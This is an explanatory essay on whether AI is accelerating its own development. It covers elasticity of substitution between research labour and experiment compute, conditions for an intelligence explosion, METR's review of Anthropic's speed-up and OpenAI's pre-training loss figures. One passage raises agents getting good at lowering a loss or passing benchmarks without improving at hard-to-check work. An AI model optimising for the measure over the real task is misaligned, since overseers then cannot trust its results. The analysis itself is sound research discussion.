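A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects to dividing the credit between algorithms and compute at all. The commenter argues that most of the algorithmic ideas would never have appeared if the price of computing had not fallen, because researchers find them by trial and error and would have run far fewer trials. Researchers would also have spent more of their time on small adjustments with no lasting value.

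Other ideas existed early but weren't worth using until models were larger. Ho suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would have been wasted on GPT-2, though both became very important for GPT-4 and its successors.

The shares then have no single value, because they depend on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose a laboratory increases its compute 100-fold and adopts a method that has a multiplier of 2 at the old scale and 10 at the new one, so that effective compute rises 1,000-fold. If the laboratory adopts the method first, the method contributes a factor of 2 and the extra compute a factor of 500, so the method's share is 10% on a logarithmic scale. If it increases compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 100 and the method a factor of 10, so the method's share is 33%. The final model is the same in both cases. The 41% and 53% above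 assume that the multiplier does not depend on scale, so they are accounting figures and do not show how much progress would remain if either input stopped growing.

The gains from compute also depend on algorithmic progress. Without better ways to keep training stable and spread it over many processors, developers could not have used such large budgets. If LSTMs were still the best architecture, the same spending would have produced much less capable models.

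Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the role of scale as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones. This evidence could support an argument either for or against very rapid progress from automated research, depending on one's other assumptions. Ho now thinks such rapid progress is less likely, because past gains relied so heavily on growing compute. But he also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only at larger scale can't easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

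## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

AI agents supply more research labour, but a laboratory still needs chips to test what they propose. If agents quadruple a laboratory's thinking, coding and analysis while its experiment compute stays the same, research should go faster, because the laboratory wastes fewer runs and learns more from each one. It probably won't go four times faster, because many of the new ideas have to wait for the same chips. The size of the gain depends on how far extra research labour can replace extra experiments.

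### Four times the labour on the same chips

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ works as in Kwa's estimate, but here it relates labour to compute. The two are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ·L^(1−γ).

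Set both inputs to 1, give them equal weights and raise labour to 4:

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6.
- With σ = 1, R = 4^0.5 = 2.
- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and R = (0.5 + 0.5×√4)² = 2.25.

| Increase in labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
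| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however much labour the laboratory adds, because the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and effort approaches 1/0.5 = 2. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above. But the three results are fairly close for a fourfold increase in labour, so the experience of today's laboratories is little evidence of what would happen with a hundred times the labour.

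### How much compute goes on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more in 2024 on experiments and other research than on the training runs that produced its released models. Figures that OpenAI had shown to investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch assumed that "several" meant two, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added them together, for a total of $5 billion. Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the compute for the final runs of released models would have cost about $500 million to rent.

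| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The $4.5 billion also covers synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, so it is an upper limit on experiment compute. The investor documents date from September 2024 and used projections for the last quarter. Still, Denain and Wu found that final runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before listing their shares. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

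Experiment compute is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. If labour grows fourfold and experiment compute threefold, the formula gives 3.43, 3.46 and 3.48 for the three elasticities. The elasticity therefore makes little difference unless labour grows much faster than compute.

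Running AI agents uses some of the new chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not publish the current figure. A chip can't run an agent and an experiment at the same time, so at some point a laboratory has to choose between more labour and more experiments.

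### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how laboratories respond to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the price ratio changes by 1%, the ratio of compute to labour should change by σ%. In logarithms:

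ln(K/L) = σ·ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from the rental prices of the processors each company probably used. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

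Their alternative version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of −0.10. Theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

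The two versions give different results because, relative to labour, computing has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. For example, if wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a fifth and training runs grow 1,000-fold, then relative to labour a FLOP costs a tenth of what it did, but an experiment at the size of the newest model costs 100 times as much. While these prices were changing, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the first version they moved money towards the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. In the second they spent more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

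Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions of their equation. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute changed σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which should not have happened if that version were correct. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from their work that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

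The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. The frontier version is affected most, because the assumption fixes the number of experiments a company could run at a third in every year, so the data can't show how laboratories respond when that number changes.

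The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With observations from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, and a different way of calculating compute prices brings it down to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

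Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But if labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33%, 41% or 46% for elasticities of substitution of 0.5, 1 and 2, and few managers could tell such similar figures apart. The figures would differ much more for ten times the labour, but no manager has run a laboratory whose labour grew tenfold while its compute stayed fixed.

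### From uplift to pace

Forecasters who need a number usually assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is close to 1, and then choose an exponent. Ryan Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the poll in which Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain at about four times. He takes the figure to mean that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, and running thousands of agents in parallel is closer to hiring more people than to speeding up each employee.

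Greenblatt assumes this relationship:

speed of AI research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, four times the labour makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs and two-thirds to better algorithms, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour.

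Kwa's estimate seems more optimistic, with speed doubling at about 3.5 times the labour. If speed is a simple power of labour, his figures imply an exponent of 0.55 and Greenblatt's imply 0.40. But Kwa's estimate covers only research and development, while Greenblatt's includes the third of progress that agents don't speed up. Kwa also took the 0.55 from Greenblatt, so their agreement on research speed adds no evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, converts a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity into progress 1.2 times as fast, which matches Greenblatt's formula.

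Anthropic's own estimate of how much labour uplift speeds up progress is far lower. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if the observed one was 4-fold. As Greenblatt understands it, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that the same doubling takes about 8 times the labour.

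| Source | Increase in labour | Speed-up | What speeds up | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 2 | AI research and development | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | 4 | 1.75 | All AI progress | 0.40 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 2 | All AI progress | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 2 | All AI progress | 0.19 |

Anthropic has not published its method. It may give compute much more weight than Greenblatt does, or it may not take its staff's "four times" to mean four times the labour. Greenblatt doubts the survey figure and puts the true gain at about 1.55 times, which by his formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

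The exponent is a judgement, and Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, four times the labour would speed up progress by 1.34 or 2.09 times. Laboratories' spending gives some evidence for a lower exponent. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly equals that input's exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. This suggests an exponent for labour nearer 0.33 than 0.55, although the estimate covers more than research and laboratories may not divide their budgets sensibly.

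Even with an exponent of 0.55 on labour, compute still strongly affects the pace of research. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. Labour would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to have the same effect.

### Ways around the limit

A laboratory can save compute by skipping experiments that would have failed. Whitfill and Wu argue that labour might replace compute mainly because researchers can select and design experiments carefully, and research preference models are an early attempt to automate the selection. The saving depends on how many experiments are wasted now. If the laboratory learns something from only one experiment in ten, perfect selection could make its experiment compute go at most ten times as far.

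Smaller proxy experiments could save more compute. If researchers could predict a change's effect on a frontier model from a run with a thousandth of the compute, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute that one full-scale test needs. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their frontier version and find that it doesn't affect whether growth becomes explosive, as long as it stays constant. A constant reduction lets a laboratory run more experiments, but each one still needs more compute as the frontier model grows. To prevent that increase, agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, and many ideas that work on the lower rungs of a ladder already fail on the upper ones.

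Fewer bugs would also help. Denain and Wu point out that failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If the chips used for experiments did useful work half the time, agents that removed all the waste would double the number of experiments. Faster training code has a similar limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel that already reaches 50% of the hardware's maximum can at most double in speed.

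Faster code may not help at all if experiments must be close to frontier scale. If a laboratory uses the compute it saves to train a larger final model, its experiments must grow too, so it can run no more of them than before.

The gains from these methods multiply. If better selection made experiment compute go 1.5 times as far, and fewer bugs and faster code each made it go twice as far, a laboratory could run six times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends when agents have used up the improvements they are good at and the rest of the recipe limits further progress.

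No amount of cleverness with small experiments helps if an improvement works only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T)·T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains from better algorithms grew with scale, which fits a milder version of this limit.

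Cunningham and colleagues also raise another explanation for this finding. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because their budgets were growing, which gave them reason to look for such methods. A laboratory with fixed compute would look for different ones. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because no leading laboratory has stopped buying chips.

### When the feedback sustains itself

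Faster research produces better models, which can do more research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that automation is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Even full automation might not achieve that if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

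Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions from an equation for the growth of algorithm quality, A:

growth in A per year = θ·A^φ·R^λ

R is research effort from the production function and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, further proportional gains get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with A. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

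| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.875, so no |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25, so yes |

The same assumptions about how hard ideas are to find can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can only become explosive if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

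The values in the last column imply a return to research, λ/(1−φ), of 1.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research, which would be high enough for an intelligence explosion if compute were no obstacle. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports a more doubtful view from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Some models of explosive growth leave out limits on experiment compute, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does explicitly.

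### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation for present systems that doesn't require σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of Ho, Denain and colleagues' work on combining benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, this product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency)

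The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Data from past models suggest that ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so one more point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. To offset this, the new model must raise research effort by at least 15% for each point it gains.

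The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If there was no measurable gain in research productivity with the first model and Anthropic's fourfold gain with the second, each point added about 9%. This is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that a gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by less, because labour is only one input.

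The table applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and some lower estimates of uplift to the same 16 points. Growth rates are logarithmic.

| Assumed labour gain | Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, counted in full | 4 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 3.1% | 4.9 |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.27 | 1.5% | 10 |

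Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The last two rows give about the same range, so his figure is reasonable if uplift is much lower than Anthropic's staff believe. He still expects very rapid progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The threshold is as uncertain as the uplift. Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included. If that is right and research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. Each ECI point would then need to add only about 7%, so the 9% figure would exceed the threshold. Neither growth rate is known well enough to rule this out.

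An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a median gain of 2 times with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average gain of 4 times with Mythos Preview soon after. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. The surveys are too informal to show this, but the next few points could matter much more than the previous 16.

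A loop above the threshold might still run slowly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises how long each cycle takes, and argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. If a laboratory needs three months to train and test each new model, it can complete at most four cycles a year, however quickly its agents find improvements.

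The acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could become very good at lowering a loss or passing benchmarks without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. A narrow acceleration could still spread to other abilities if an agent working on a narrow target discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from far less data.

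These calculations all hold outside inputs fixed to isolate AI's effect on research. A laboratory with a better model can also earn more revenue or raise more money, and spend it on chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one in which AI speeds up research directly, but it eases a shortage of compute that extra labour can't fully make up for.

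## Whether progress has sped up, and how much is due to AI

A laboratory's speed-up factor is its present pace of progress divided by its pace in an earlier period. A factor of 2 means it now achieves in one year what used to take two, whatever the cause. AI's share of the speed-up is harder to estimate, because a company that starts using agents also hires people and buys chips, and its staff have new ideas. In November 2026, METR published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share of it, and OpenAI published losses for its base models that show an acceleration. METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, while OpenAI attributed a smaller part of its own to AI.

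### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the team had four researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant data too sensitive to share.

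METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measure of progress was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

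Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement, and it is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for faults in the index as well as error in the fitted trend.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's staff disagreed even after seeing the internal evidence, though most of those who worked on the project estimated about 2.

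### What the speed-up implies about algorithms

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Growth in Anthropic's compute may still account for much of its progress, but if compute grew no faster than before, it can't explain why progress sped up.

Better algorithms and data would then have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must have sped up by more than the total did. If they accounted for a share s of the earlier progress, and the total is now F times as fast, then:

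speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (F − 1)/s

| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Total pace 1.3 times | Total pace 1.9 times | Total pace 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 53% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The first two shares are Ho and colleagues' central estimates, and the third is Greenblatt's assumption. With METR's figure of 1.9, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as before. The shares are industry-wide estimates or a forecaster's assumption, so they may not fit Anthropic. "Algorithms" covers everything except training compute, including post-training and better data, so the table doesn't show how much pre-training sped up. METR saw internal figures on pre-training, but its public report gives no acceleration figure for any single stage of training.

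### How much of it AI caused

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this number is very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and other causes account for 0.18. AI would then be responsible for about 38% of all current progress, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.18 times as fast as before.

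Other causes probably played a large part when progress began to accelerate in late 2025. Four months later, in February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development, according to the company's own index. If AI caused much of the early speed-up, it must have done so by assisting researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helps mainly in this way, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

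In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an explainer from the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez says METR argued that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This is a good argument against any single event, but a weaker one against a series of unrelated improvements, which a company with more researchers could also produce. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't check how METR ruled out that possibility.

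Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

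METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. The polls therefore fit METR's estimate only if staff exaggerate, or if their extra output is worth much less than 12 times the labour.

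### Bottlenecks and missing evidence

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

A shortage of experiment compute could slow research substantially without stopping it. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1, four times the labour on the same chips only doubled research effort, but effort could still keep growing. METR's finding is evidence against a hard ceiling in the near future, but we can't infer from it how much faster Anthropic would move with more chips.

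Readers cannot judge the finding for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have debated it.

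METR depends on the companies it assesses for access, and it has acknowledged that it might lose access if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the published version "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

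### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had set a threshold for stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development, which it plans to have in place when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

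METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

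Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" depends partly on whether the threshold applies to the total pace of progress or only to the part caused by AI. METR's figure of 1.9 for the total pace is very close to the threshold. For the part caused by AI, METR's central figures imply a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, because other causes would have raised the pace to 1.18 anyway. Cotra read METR's findings together with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

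Anthropic also published estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe each new model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up | Basis |
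|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | below 2 | AI's effect on research |
| Private version of the same report | just below 2 | central estimate |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | company's estimate |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 | company's estimate |
| METR, AECI alone | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | includes newer unreleased models |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | all the evidence it saw |

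The first figure is a lower bound, and the later ones use different sets of models, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 isn't evidence that Anthropic sped up between September and November. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised the company's own analysis of its pace in the weeks after METR's publication.

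### OpenAI's loss figures

The best public evidence about pre-training itself comes from OpenAI. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, reports losses on the company's internal codebase. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI now relies on those numbers most. The last two columns of this table convert his figures into perplexity and the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

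| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki's plot of the losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026. In a footnote, he attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

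It would be useful to convert these losses into compute multipliers, but nobody knows the floor, E. Suppose that the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −a. The increase in effective compute between an earlier loss L₁ and a later loss L₂ is then:

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a)

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives *a* ≈ 0.18 when a developer divides compute well between parameters and data. It describes different data and older models, so the next table only illustrates the problem.

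| Assumed floor | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Gain from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.30 | 2.0 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.50 | 2.7 times | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 3.6 times | 39 times |
| 0.65 | 4.4 times | about 120 times |

The same fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could represent a gain of less than 3 times or more than 100 times, depending on the floor. Pachocki similarly warns that progress will appear to slow as the loss approaches the floor, while smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in ability. Even if the floor were known, the gain would reflect both larger training runs and better methods. To find the compute multiplier, one would have to divide the gain by the growth in actual training compute, which OpenAI has not published for these models.

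The size of the acceleration depends on where the floor is, but effective compute grew faster in 2026 for any floor. By the formula above, its growth rate is proportional to the yearly fall in loss divided by the distance left to the floor. In 2026 the loss fell faster and the distance was shorter, so the growth rate must have risen. If the loss fell twice as fast as in an earlier period, the growth rate at least doubled. Both conclusions assume that the scaling law keeps the same exponent, which is plausible but unproven for models this far beyond the old data.

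### Why the two explanations differ

METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of OpenAI's to automation. Both could be right even if AI helps the two companies about equally, because other causes may contribute more at OpenAI. Suppose AI adds 0.7 to the pace at each laboratory. If other causes add 0.2 at Anthropic, AI accounts for 78% of the acceleration there. If new computing centres and older research projects add 1.3 at OpenAI, AI accounts for 35%. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a cause at Anthropic, while Pachocki names investment in compute as one of the main causes at OpenAI.

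The measures also cover different stages of training. The AECI scores finished models, so it rises when a laboratory improves reinforcement learning or any other stage after pre-training, whereas OpenAI's losses measure only the base model. AI may well have sped up post-training first, because agents can test many post-training ideas quickly when programs can mark the answers, while a new pre-training recipe has to work on larger and larger models before a laboratory trusts it.

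The two estimates also cover different periods. METR's 80% is for October 2026, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. Pachocki was explaining a whole year of falling losses. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, so they can't have had much influence on base models designed in 2025. Pachocki's remark about the most recent models suggests that automation's share would be larger if he counted only the end of the year.

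It is also unclear how to divide the credit between people and agents. If a person had an idea in 2024 and agents made it work in 2026, the result could count as long-term research or as automation. METR asks how much slower Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which would give agents credit for producing the result sooner. Pachocki may have counted only the changes that agents proposed or tested with little human help. Neither laboratory has published a list of changes showing what people and agents contributed to each.

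Pachocki's explanation is the more direct evidence about pre-training, and it suggests that AI played a minor part for most of 2026. However, it is one company's judgement of its own work, given in a single footnote without a percentage. METR's estimate is more detailed and comes from outside the company, but it covers all stages of model development.

### Do released models show it?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. People developed the first reasoning models before AI agents did much research, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

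The trend has been steadier since then. The best score on Epoch AI's index of released models rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no clear change in pace in October 2025. Mowshowitz, who believes progress is accelerating, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

The acceleration measured on Anthropic's index depends heavily on which models are included. The company had fitted a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year to its best models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it, or about four weeks ahead, so an observer without access to Mythos would have seen hardly any acceleration.

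METR could also include three newer internal models, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, according to The Indian Express. Public indexes will include these models, or their successors, only after release. If METR is right, the trend on Epoch's index should become steeper over the next year, unless Anthropic holds back its best models or its rivals set the record at a slower pace. Outsiders will be able to test this prediction, but few other parts of METR's conclusion.

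### The choice of baseline

A speed-up factor also depends on the earlier pace it is compared with. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than the one METR measured, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.52.

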